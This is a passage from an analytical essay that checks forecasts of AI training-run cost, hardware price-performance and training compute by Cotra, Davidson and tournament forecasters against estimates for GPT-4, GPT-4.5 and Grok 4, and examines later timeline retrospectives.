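| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x |
| Purchase of the cluster | 40 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.0x |

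The choice of cost measure changes the estimated cost of a training run by a factor of up to twenty but barely changes the growth rate. Leaving out Google's models, whose costs are the least certain, raises the growth rate, and the remaining models fit a straight line better. The headline growth rate of 2.4x may therefore be low partly because of the prices estimated for TPUs.

Epoch AI's dashboard of current trends now lists training costs as rising 3.5x a year. The dashboard gives no sample or interval for that rate, but shows it next to the 5x growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020, so the two probably describe the same models. If so, the 3.5x rate covers only language models since 2020, including the runs of 2024 and later, while the 2024 paper covered models of all kinds from 2016 to 2023, including image and game-playing systems. In September 2025, Epoch AI was still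 giving 2.4x for the ten largest models, so the 3.5x does not replace the older figure for the older sample.

The 3.5x annual growth in cost may not be an independent measurement either. Epoch AI could have obtained it by dividing the 5x annual growth in compute by the long-run growth in hardware FLOP per dollar, which is about 1.4x a year. The 2.4x comes from a direct fit to cost estimates, but compute for the ten largest models grew about 4.2x a year after 2018, which implies that FLOP per dollar grew 1.75x a year. The long-run hardware trend is too slow to explain that, unless the switch to lower-precision arithmetic made up the difference.

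Five years of growth at 3.5x a year gives costs 6.6 times as high as five years at 2.4x. The known runs imply a rate between the two. In 2023 dollars, starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4x a year would put the largest run of July 2025 at about $300 million, and 3.5x would put it at a little over $700 million. Grok 4's estimated cost is about $460 million, which implies growth of 2.9x a year.

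Measuring from GPT-3 gives nearly the same growth rate. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for its whole development cost $4 million. They find that development typically costs 2.2 times as much as the final run, which implies about $1.8 million for the run. The cost of the largest run then grew 3.0x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Using rental cost for GPT-4 lowers the recent rate to about 2.1x a year, because rental prices fell toward the cost of ownership between GPT-4 and Grok 4. I would use 3x a year as the best single estimate of growth in the cost of the largest run since 2020, with 2.4x and 3.5x as reasonable bounds.

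Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run to date, using Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, the record was still roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, about where Grok 4 had put it a year earlier. This is weak evidence that spending has stopped growing, because the database has costs for only some models.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown 37% a year over the long run, doubling every 2.2 years. The estimate compares leading data-center GPUs at release. Epoch AI uses one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip server, which includes the surrounding hardware, and adjusts for inflation in the data industry. Cottier and colleagues used a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38%, a year, taken from a similar series at 32-bit precision.

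The use of 32-bit precision matters because developers now train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also measures 32-bit speed, and it warns that real training performance may be higher than its chart shows. Series based on 32-bit speed omit the one-time gain from switching formats.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is growth of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Unlike the earlier one, it measures how much computing speed the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter. It weights each chip by total spending on it, so a cheap, fast chip that few people bought hardly affects the result. The price covers only the chip, not the server, and an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The 49% is adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment it is 45%, because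 inflation offsets part of the fall in the price of computing.

From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. Buyers spent about 70% of the total on the H100 and its close relative the H200 in the second quarter of 2024, and the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, which gives 1.8 to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for nearly 80% of spending, and average performance per dollar had been roughly doubling each year. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

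Measuring the trend in mid-2024 would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped, while measuring only the following eighteen months would have shown a doubling every year. Even the 49% depends on the method, since comparing the first and last quarters of the series gives a factor of 2.5, or 40% a year. It is also not clear that progress has sped up. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also 49% a year over nine years.

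The largest runs of 2025 got little of the Blackwell gain. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 both assume H100s, so what these runs paid for compute reflects the flat part of the curve:

| Run | Cost, 2020 dollars | FLOP per 2020 dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rental | $68M to $83M | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4, amortized | $34M | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4.5, rental, at 40% of peak speed | $320M | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
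| Grok 4, at 40% of peak speed | $390M | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $390M | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2 a year, depending on which rows one compares. That range is too wide to choose between annual growth rates of 37% and 49%, so the hardware series are better evidence for the growth rate, though the runs are better evidence for how many FLOP a dollar bought.

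### The final run and the rest of the bill

OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024. According to the press reports that Epoch AI drew on, $3 billion went to training, $1.8 billion to running models for users, and $1 billion to research compute, "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024, for a total of $5 billion on research and development. That total would be $6 billion if the cost was spread over three years, or $4 billion if the $1 billion was all of the year's research spending.

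The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of that year are projections. The figures are plausible, since OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and by all accounts lost a lot of money.

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. Under other readings of the research figure, the share is 8% to 12%. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million. OpenAI spent the rest of the $5 billion on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

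That is a much higher ratio than Cottier and colleagues assumed for earlier models. They estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2, and put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. They had limited evidence for the ratio. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14% to the compute of the main run, Meta's engineers put the total for OPT-175B at about twice the cost of the largest run, and BLOOM's developers used 63% of their compute on smaller models. The two estimates also differ in scope, since the ratio of 2.2 covers work on one model, while OpenAI's bill covers everything its researchers did in a year, including work toward later models. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than a final run, so a ratio of ten in dollars means a smaller ratio in FLOP.

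Two Chinese developers disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, which Denain and Wu compare with OpenAI's leaked figures. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is particularly uncertain. The share was therefore low at all three companies, in both disclosed and leaked figures, although three companies is still a small sample.

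Cotra had expected the ratio of a project's total cost to the cost of its final run to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive. OpenAI's ratio was about 10 in 2024, counting compute but not salaries, so it was still at or above the top of her range. This left developers plenty of room to pay for larger final runs by spending less on everything else.

The largest numbers in the news are even further from the cost of a training run. OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 covers research and serving customers as well as training. Data center prices cover buildings and equipment that the owner uses for years. The Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has capital costs of about $35 billion. If a developer used all of it for a three-month run, and everything in it lost value as fast as chips do, the run would cost about $2.8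 billion. The true figure would be lower, because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips.

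## Comparing the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 with the measurements

OpenAI finished the final run for GPT-4.5 around September 2024, and no known run completed by the end of that year cost more. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known training run. GPT-4.5 can therefore test the forecasts for the end of 2024, and Grok 4 those for 2025. Costs are in 2020 dollars, to match Cotra's:

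| Run | Cost | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $320M | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | $390M | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is based on 185 million H100-hours at an assumed 40% of peak speed. The table below gives each forecast, followed by the measured value divided by the forecast. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low, and a dash means the forecaster gave no figure.

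| Forecast | Cost of the run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra 2020, best guess for 2025 | $1B (0.39) | 4 × 10¹⁷ (3.2) | 4 × 10²⁶ (1.25) |
| Cotra 2020, conservative | $300M (1.3) | 4 × 10¹⁷ (3.2) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ (4.2) |
| Cotra 2022, best guess for 2025 | $1B (0.39) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (0.34) | 3.8 × 10²⁷ (0.13) |
| OpenAI's 3.4-month trend, extended from AlphaStar to 2025 | – | – | 2.6 × 10²⁸ (0.02) |
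| Epoch AI's projection with a slowdown, 2025 | – | – | 8 × 10²⁵ (6.3) |
| Epoch AI's cost forecast, 2025 | $380M (1.0) | – | – |
| Tournament superforecasters, end of 2024 | $35M (9.1) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (1.2) | 2.5 × 10²⁵ (11) |
| Tournament experts, end of 2024 | $60M (5.3) | – | – |

The 3.4-month doubling trend gives a forecast about fifty times too high, as Lohn and Musser's cost calculations had suggested it would. Epoch AI's projection is too low by a factor of six, and the top of its 95% interval, 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is below the lowest plausible figure for Grok 4.

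Epoch AI's forecast of $380 million for the cost of the largest run of 2025 was almost exactly right, but its separate forecast of that run's compute was much too low. Together, the two forecasts imply about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a sixth of what xAI got.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

In 2020, Cotra's best guess for 2025 was that a developer would pay $1 billion for a training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 25% more. That difference is small for a five-year forecast of a quantity that grew more than a thousandfold, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in the Grok 4 estimate.

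The two inputs were much less accurate. Grok 4 cost 2.6 times less than Cotra projected, and each dollar bought 3.2 times more computation. Correcting only one of the two inputs makes the forecast of training compute worse:

- With the right cost and her price, $390 million × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times too low.
- With her cost and the right price, $1 billion × 1.3 × 10¹⁸ = 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2.6 times too high.

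If both errors had been in the same direction, the compute forecast would have been off by a factor of about eight.

The errors may have offset each other for a reason. A developer might choose the size of a run first, for example ten times the compute of its last model, as Musk said of Grok 3. Cheaper chips would then reduce the cost of the run without changing its size, so a forecaster who underestimated FLOP per dollar would tend to overestimate spending. In Cotra's model, a company instead decides how much money to spend, and the price of chips determines how much compute it gets, which would make the close match a coincidence. Two runs are too few to tell which description is better, and developers probably do some of each.

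Cotra's spending forecast was too high. She predicted a $20 million run by the end of 2020. GPT-3, the largest known language model run that year, cost at most $4.6 million by the usual estimates, so her prediction was at least four times too high unless a company kept a much larger run secret. Her prediction of an $80 million run by the end of 2021 was closer. GPT-4 cost $68 million to $83 million in 2020 dollars at rental prices, and OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, eight months after the date she predicted.

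Ajeya Cotra became more confident about the billion-dollar run after GPT-4 came out. She had called it "a little less likely" in 2022, but in *Language models surprised us* (2023), she and Kelsey Piper wrote that the largest run would probably cross $1 billion by 2025. No published estimate puts any run released by the end of 2025 above $1 billion. Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million was too low by a factor of only 1.3, but it gives a poor compute forecast because it doesn't overestimate spending enough to offset her low figure for FLOP per dollar.

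### Her 2022 correction

In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar for 2025 by a factor of 9.4, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. The measured value for Grok 4 is 3.2 times her first estimate and a third of her second. She was right to raise the estimate, but the new one was about as far off as the old one.

The correction to FLOP per dollar made the compute forecast much worse. Forecast spending was still 2.6 times too high, and FLOP per dollar was now 3 times too high, so the two errors multiplied instead of offsetting each other. At the corrected price, a $1 billion run would have used 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 7.6 times as much as Grok 4. The ends of the correction's ranges give 4.8 to 10.8 times as much as Grok 4. Even the conservative spending forecast gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice Grok 4's compute.

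The 2022 estimate is easier to judge as a price for chip time. An H100 running at half its peak speed, as Cotra assumed, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. For a dollar to buy the estimated 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, an hour would have to cost 47 cents in 2020 dollars, or about 60 cents in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI used a price of about $2 an hour for Grok 4.

The cost of GPT-4 shows where the error came from. Cotra's revised figure for 2020, 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, implies a price of about 60 cents an hour for an A100 running at half its peak speed. GPT-4's amortized cost was $40 million for 57 million chip-hours, or 70 cents an hour (60 cents in 2020 dollars). Her price was therefore right for a large company that owned its chips, but only by 2022, when those chips had already lost much of their value.

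She had assigned that price to 2020, and her trend raised FLOP per dollar by a further 1.7x over the next two years. She also assumed that runs achieved half of peak speed, while GPT-4 probably achieved about a third, which accounts for another 1.5x. With both factors, her revised figure for 2022 was 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, about 2.7 times GPT-4's. The gap for Grok 4 in 2025 was about the same size, so most of that error was already present in 2022.

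Her original estimate was more accurate than she thought in 2022, if it is read as a rental price. It gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2022, while GPT-4's training got 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 3.1 × 10¹⁷ at rental prices, or 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. The gap then widened as rental prices fell toward the cost of owning the chips.

### The ratio of project cost to final-run cost

Cotra expected a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run once runs became expensive. The accuracy of her forecast depends on how a project is defined.

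Adding staff pay, at 29% to 49% of the total, raises Cottier and colleagues' median ratio for a single model from 2.2 to between 3.1 and 4.3, which is within Cotra's range. For everything OpenAI spent on research in 2024, the ratio was about ten for compute alone, and adding staff pay at the same shares would raise it to between 14 and 20. Those shares come from earlier models, so the adjusted ratio for OpenAI is only a rough estimate.

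The broader ratio helps explain why Cotra's spending forecast was too high. She used a ratio of five when she set the long-run cap on spending. At that ratio, OpenAI's research and development budget for compute in 2024 would have included $1 billion for final runs, twice what it spent on them. Cotra was about right on how much money a leading developer would have for research compute by the middle of the decade, but she overestimated the share that would go into one run.

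This comparison favors her forecast in one respect, because her 2 to 10 range referred to a project built around one very large model, while OpenAI was also paying for many smaller projects, including image and video models. OpenAI could have spent $1 billion on a single run in 2024 if it had cut back on experiments, but it evidently thought the experiments were worth more.

### The forecasting tournament

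The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4.5 cost about nine times as much. It counts, although OpenAI did not release it until February 2025, because the question included unreleased models. The median for the top of the superforecasters' range was $70 million, which was too low by a factor of 4.6. The experts' forecast of $60 million was too low by a factor of five.

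The superforecasters' forecast was out of date almost immediately. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still going on, and at rental prices it cost about twice what the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost more than two years later. By 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* was describing the forecast as inaccurate. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes Epoch AI's estimate of $60 million for the largest reasonable run of that year.

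The forecasters couldn't have known GPT-4's cost, since OpenAI announced the model in March 2023 and outsiders estimated its cost even later. One team reasoned that a shortage of training data would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. But there was some public evidence that OpenAI could train a larger model. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, which made runs well above $35 million affordable.

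Most of the error in the 2024 forecast came from its starting point. The $35 million forecast was 3.5 times the $10 million that some teams took as the current cost. The same increase applied to GPT-4's rental cost would have given $240 million to $290 million, fairly close to GPT-4.5's $320 million.

The forecasts for later years were also too low. Cotra and Piper report that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, but GPT-4.5 had exceeded that range by 2024. It cost about $300 million, which is what the superforecasters' growth rate implies for 2050.

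The superforecasters did much better on the price of computation. Their median was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was about 8 × 10¹⁷. This reverses the 2023 comparison's judgment that Cotra's 2022 figure would "necessarily prove more accurate". That comparison relied on an Epoch AI estimate for the best available hardware, about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. A chip delivers that much computation per dollar only if it runs near its peak speed for years, but training runs achieve less than half of peak, and their cost also includes servers and networks. The superforecasters were somewhat lucky, because the question asked for the retail price, which leaves out both large buyers' discounts and the cost of the surrounding equipment, and these omissions partly cancel.

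#### When the superforecasters' inputs reach Grok 4

Grok 4 used about 20 times the 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the superforecasters' medians imply for the end of 2024. At their growth rates, 1.09x a year for spending and 1.18x for FLOP per dollar, compute grows about 1.29x a year. The time needed to grow 20-fold at that rate is

**log(20.4) / log(1.29) ≈ 12 years**

which puts a run the size of Grok 4 at the end of 2036, more than eleven years after xAI released it.

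The forecasters weren't asked for a value in every year, so the constant growth rate is an inference, and their answers for 2030 suggest faster growth at first. If the largest run cost $100 million in 2030, the low end of the range that Cotra and Piper give, and spending then grew steadily to about $300 million in 2050, the date would be earlier, at about 2035. If the starting values were $70 million and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the optimistic ends of the superforecasters' ranges, and the growth rates were the fastest in those ranges, the date would be early 2029, which is still years too late.

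#### Other evidence on the accuracy of crowds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes accuracy on the 38 resolved questions but gives no score for the cost of the largest run or the price of computing, so the comparisons above can't be checked against it. It does show the same tendency on AI capabilities. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field gave them 24.6%.

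The summary reports that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Applying that rule here, with $10 million growing 3x a year from October 2022, gives about $110 million at the end of 2024. That is still three times too low, but much closer than $35 million.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, predicted training compute directly. Their median forecast for one date in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Metaculus settled the question at 321,000, about nineteen times the median. The question opened in January 2021, so some of the forecasts may have been made well before GPT-4. Forecasts on a later question about cost, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, were closer. The median for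 the first year it covered was $128 million, and Metaculus settled on $178 million.

### How much the measurements affect the verdicts

The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 are uncertain, and there is more than one reasonable way to price the models. The table shows the ratios for Cotra's forecasts under different estimates and pricing methods. She forecast spending of $1 billion for both 2024 and 2025, so the cost ratio applies to both years.

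| Measurement | Cost | FLOP per dollar, 2020 forecast | FLOP per dollar, 2022 forecast | Compute, 2020 forecast | Compute, 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, central figures | 0.39 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4, ignoring inflation | 0.49 | 2.6 | 0.27 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4, if renting had cost twice as much | 0.78 | 1.6 | 0.17 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4, same chip-hours at 40% of peak speed | 0.39 | 2.3 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
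| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed | 0.56 | 2.2 | 0.23 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4, 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak speed | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.24 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.5 at 40% of peak speed | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.5, compute from Epoch AI's list | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Cotra's 2020 compute forecast is within a factor of 2.3 of the measurement in every row but the last, while her 2022 forecast is at least four times too high in every row. Her correction therefore made the forecast worse, regardless of how the runs are measured.

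If GPT-4.5 had used the listed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, OpenAI would have got less computation per dollar in 2024 than it got two years earlier for GPT-4, which was trained on older chips. That is hard to believe, so the row above it is a better guide.

The claim that Cotra overestimated spending is less certain. If Grok 4 used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of its range, at an ordinary 40% of peak speed, the run would have taken about 625 million H100-hours, or 130 days on all 200,000 of xAI's chips. It would have cost about $1.25 billion, or $1 billion in 2020 dollars, exactly as she forecast. For this to be true, xAI would have had to use two and a half times as many chip-hours as Epoch AI estimated, which is possible but not likely.

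Using rental prices matters less for Grok 4 than it would have for earlier runs. Cottier and colleagues expected rental prices to overstate what leading developers paid, since most own their chips or have private agreements. For Grok 4 the two measures agree, so the row that doubles the rental cost is included to check whether the conclusion holds, not as a likely estimate. Even at double the cost, her forecast is slightly too high.

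Inflation has little effect on the comparison if both figures are in the same year's dollars. Comparing Grok 4's $490 million directly with Cotra's forecast of $1 billion makes the forecast look about twice too high, but the correct factor is 2.6.

The size of the superforecasters' error depends more on which run is used. Their forecast of $35 million is 4.6 to 17 times too low for GPT-4.5, which has an 80% range of $160 million to $600 million in 2020 dollars. The error is much smaller if only models released by the end of 2024 count. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Grok 4 cost nine times as much as Meta's Llama 3, which implies about $54 million for Llama 3, or $43 million in 2020 dollars. That would make the forecast only 1.2 times too low. But the question covered unreleased runs, and GPT-4 had cost more than Llama 3 at rental prices two years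 earlier.

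## Growth rates, and how much of the error in the dates they explain

The largest known training run of 2025 used about 25% more compute than Cotra had forecast in 2020. She expected training compute to grow about 1.9x a year after 2025, and at that rate a 25% difference moves the date of any later milestone by only about four months. Yet Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten no longer finds it plausible that transformative AI will arrive in the 2050s, and puts the range of current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If he is right, most of her error came from the growth rates or from her estimate of how much compute it needs.

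Two retrospectives have tried to estimate how much each factor contributed to the error in the dates. John Crox updated Davidson's model with newer data in 2025, and Alexander drew on Crox's work for his 2026 post about Cotra. Both rely on Epoch AI's growth measurements, which also show how developers made their training runs larger.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimated how much each of these grew for models that ranked among the ten largest at release:

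| What grew | Growth per year since 2018 | 80% interval | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI gets by fitting training compute directly. Developers often disclose only one or two of the three figures, so each trend covers a different set of models. For the models with all three, the product of the three grew 4.3x a year. Utilization grew about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had data on it for only 22 models and left it out.

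Based on the number of chips and the speed of each chip, the computing power behind the largest runs grew 2.4x a year. In a separate dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is 2.5x a year.

To compare these rates with the forecasts, we convert them into dollars. More chips and longer runs both add chip-hours, which grew 1.69 × 1.53, or 2.6x a year. If an hour on a leading chip costs about the same from one generation to the next, the cost of a run also grows 2.6x a year, within the 2.4x to 3.5x range of the direct cost estimates. Chip-hours account for almost three-quarters of the growth in compute. Epoch AI similarly found that most of the growth in compute for notable models since 2010 came from higher spending.

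Faster chips are not necessarily cheaper per FLOP, since their price can rise too. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved 1.35x a year, a little less than the 1.41x for speed, so the average price of a chip must have risen by about 4% a year. Here is how the measured rates compare with what the models assumed:

| Growth per year | Measured | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson, before investment accelerates | Superforecasters, 2024–2050 |
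|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars per run | 2.4x to 3.5x | 2.6x to 4.0x | 1.3x to 1.4x | 1.9x | 1.09x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.35x | 1.32x | 1.32x | slightly above 1x | 1.18x |
| Training compute | 4x to 5x | 3.5x to 5.3x | 1.7x to 1.9x | 1.8x to 2.1x | 1.3x |

Cotra's rates for 2020 to 2025 match the measurements in every row. Her lower rates apply after 2025, so earlier measurements can't test them. Davidson's rates are more clearly wrong, because his slow early phase begins in 2022 and overlaps with the measurements.

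Longer training runs explain less of the recent growth in compute than their one-third share since 2018 suggests. Epoch AI found that training time for language models ranked in the top five at release has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), based on 38 models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that frontier compute grew 4.8x a year over the same period, with about a third of the growth coming from longer runs. But on a logarithmic scale, 1.4x a year is only about a fifth of 4.8x, and a third would require runs to lengthen 1.7x a year. The one-third figure probably comes from the older analysis, which started in 2018 and included models of all kinds.

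The growth in training compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4 had the same components. Chip-hours rose from 57 million to 246 million in 2.3 years, or 1.9x a year, and the switch from A100s to H100s contributed another 1.6x a year. Together these give 3.1x a year, but estimated compute grew 3.9x a year. The remaining 1.3x comes from utilization, which rose from 33% for GPT-4 to an unusually high 57% for Grok 4 if both compute estimates are correct. If xAI's utilization was closer to normal, compute grew more slowly than Epoch AI estimates.

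### The update of Davidson's model

Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's. Training compute had been growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithms improving about 3x a year, so he assumed effective compute grew about 12x a year. The rate in the original interactive model was about 2.5x.

Most of the 2.5x a year follows from Davidson's inputs. He assumed that before the "wake-up", the point when investors recognize AI's value, the share of world output spent on computing would grow 19% a year, the share of that computing used for training 55%, and the world economy 3%. Multiplied together, these give 1.9x a year. Research on algorithms brings the total to about 2.3x, and population growth and slowly improving hardware account for the rest.

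To match the faster growth in spending, Crox raised only the share of computing used for training. He did not change the growth in chip production because the AI boom had not yet increased it much. Even after the wake-up, raising growth in semiconductor spending from 19% to 40% a year brought the model's takeoff forward by only about four months.

He also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for full automation. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% would take about a million times as much effective compute. With the 2024 systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, full automation would need 2 × 10³² instead of Davidson's 10³⁶.

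The two changes had these effects on the model's date for full automation of the economy:

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox wrote that the faster inputs account for about half of the shift in the date. That is true if they are applied first, when they move the date by five or six years out of a total of eleven or twelve. If the lower requirement is applied first, the faster inputs move the date by only another three or four years, so their share is between a third and a half, depending on the order. Roughly half of the increase in effective compute growth comes from training compute, so on this crude split, underestimating the growth of training compute explains only two or three years of the shift.

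The model's dates are only five or six years apart, which is surprisingly little for such a large error in the growth rate. Reaching 10³⁶ effective FLOP from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ would take until about 2049 at a constant 2.5x a year, and until about 2032 at 12x. The model's dates are closer together because its growth isn't constant. Davidson's original version already expects investment to accelerate, which brings the date forward from 2049 to 2040. In the faster version, limits on further growth probably take effect sooner. For example, the model caps training at 10% of the available computing.

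Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average of three scenarios, and he assumed in two of them that growth slows after 2025. Full automation arrives by the end of 2026 in his aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in his central one, and in 2035 in his conservative one.

In a reply to a reader, Crox agreed that data centers would probably cost more than his scenarios allowed. He pointed out that GPT-4.5's final run had taken only a small part of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If a single run takes about 5% of a company's compute budget instead of 50%, his projected cost for the run could still be right. But he could then no longer use that cost to show that a developer could afford the whole effort, which was part of his argument.

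### The table in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

Alexander's post compares the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed with Epoch AI's measurements. It breaks growth in training compute into willingness to spend, the price of compute and the length of training runs, then multiplies it by algorithmic progress to get growth in effective compute. By Epoch AI's measurements, training compute grew 3.6x a year and effective compute 10.7x. Alexander attributes the error in the date mostly to algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed algorithms would improve about 1.3x a year, but they improved about 3x.

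The measured column appears to come from Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth. Rounded to one decimal place, that breakdown gives 1.7x for chips, 1.5x for run length and 1.4x for speed. These multiply to 3.57x, and multiplying that by 3.0 gives 10.7x. Both figures match the post. If the column does come from this breakdown, its figure for willingness to spend is growth in the number of chips and excludes longer runs.

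Cotra's spending forecast already accounted for run length, because she forecast the cost of a run's chip time. Davidson's inputs probably did too, because a run that occupies the same chips for twice as long uses twice the share of a year's computing. Alexander nevertheless wrote that both had ignored run length. One reader of his post checked the units and found that the separate factor for time is correct only if the price row means computing speed per dollar.

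The comparison also mixes two periods. Alexander's example of how to read the table uses spending growth of 1.4x a year, which is Cotra's rate for the years after 2025. She expected 2.6x to 4.0x a year before then. The 1.4x rate looks close to the 1.7x growth in the number of chips, but measured growth in chip-hours was 2.6x a year, almost twice 1.4x and at the bottom of her range for the earlier period. She was close on spending growth up to 2025, but the rates that seem to be in the table don't show it.

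Most of the differences between the measured growth rates have simple explanations. The 3.6x figure is the product of three trends with different gaps in the data, while 4.2x is a direct fit to the same group of models. The 5x figure covers only language models since 2020, and 4x to 5x is Epoch AI's 2024 summary of several samples. For the largest models, rates that include the years before 2018 are higher still. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that this is because early experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

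The figures for expected growth are harder to reconcile. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6x a year, while Crox puts Davidson's figure at 2.5x. Multiplying Cotra's assumptions together gives 4.6x to 6.9x a year for 2020 to 2025 and about 2.4x after that. Alexander may have averaged her path from GPT-3 to 2030, which does give 3.6x, though he doesn't say so. Or he may have mistakenly repeated the 3.6x figure for measured training compute.

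Cotra's median date of 2050 fits effective compute growth of 2.5x a year better than 3.6x. Alexander describes the gap between 2020's models and transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 2.5x a year would close that gap by 2050, after 30 years, while 3.6x would close it by 2042, after 22 years.

The share of the gap that training compute explains depends on which growth rates are compared. On a logarithmic scale, it explains about a quarter of the gap between the expected 3.6x growth and the measured 10.7x. With Cotra's later rates, the share is 44%, and it rises to 54% if the measured 3.6x growth in training compute is replaced with the 5x for language models. All three comparisons use at least some of her assumptions about later years to judge earlier growth. For 2020 to 2025 alone, her growth rates for compute were about right, so training compute explains almost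 none of the gap.

When Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers alone, it estimated AGI in late 2034, not in 2030 as Alexander writes. The rest of the shift to 2030 came from Crox's estimate that current systems can already automate 2.5% of AI research, which is a judgment about AI's abilities, not a measured trend.

### How spending and prices move the date

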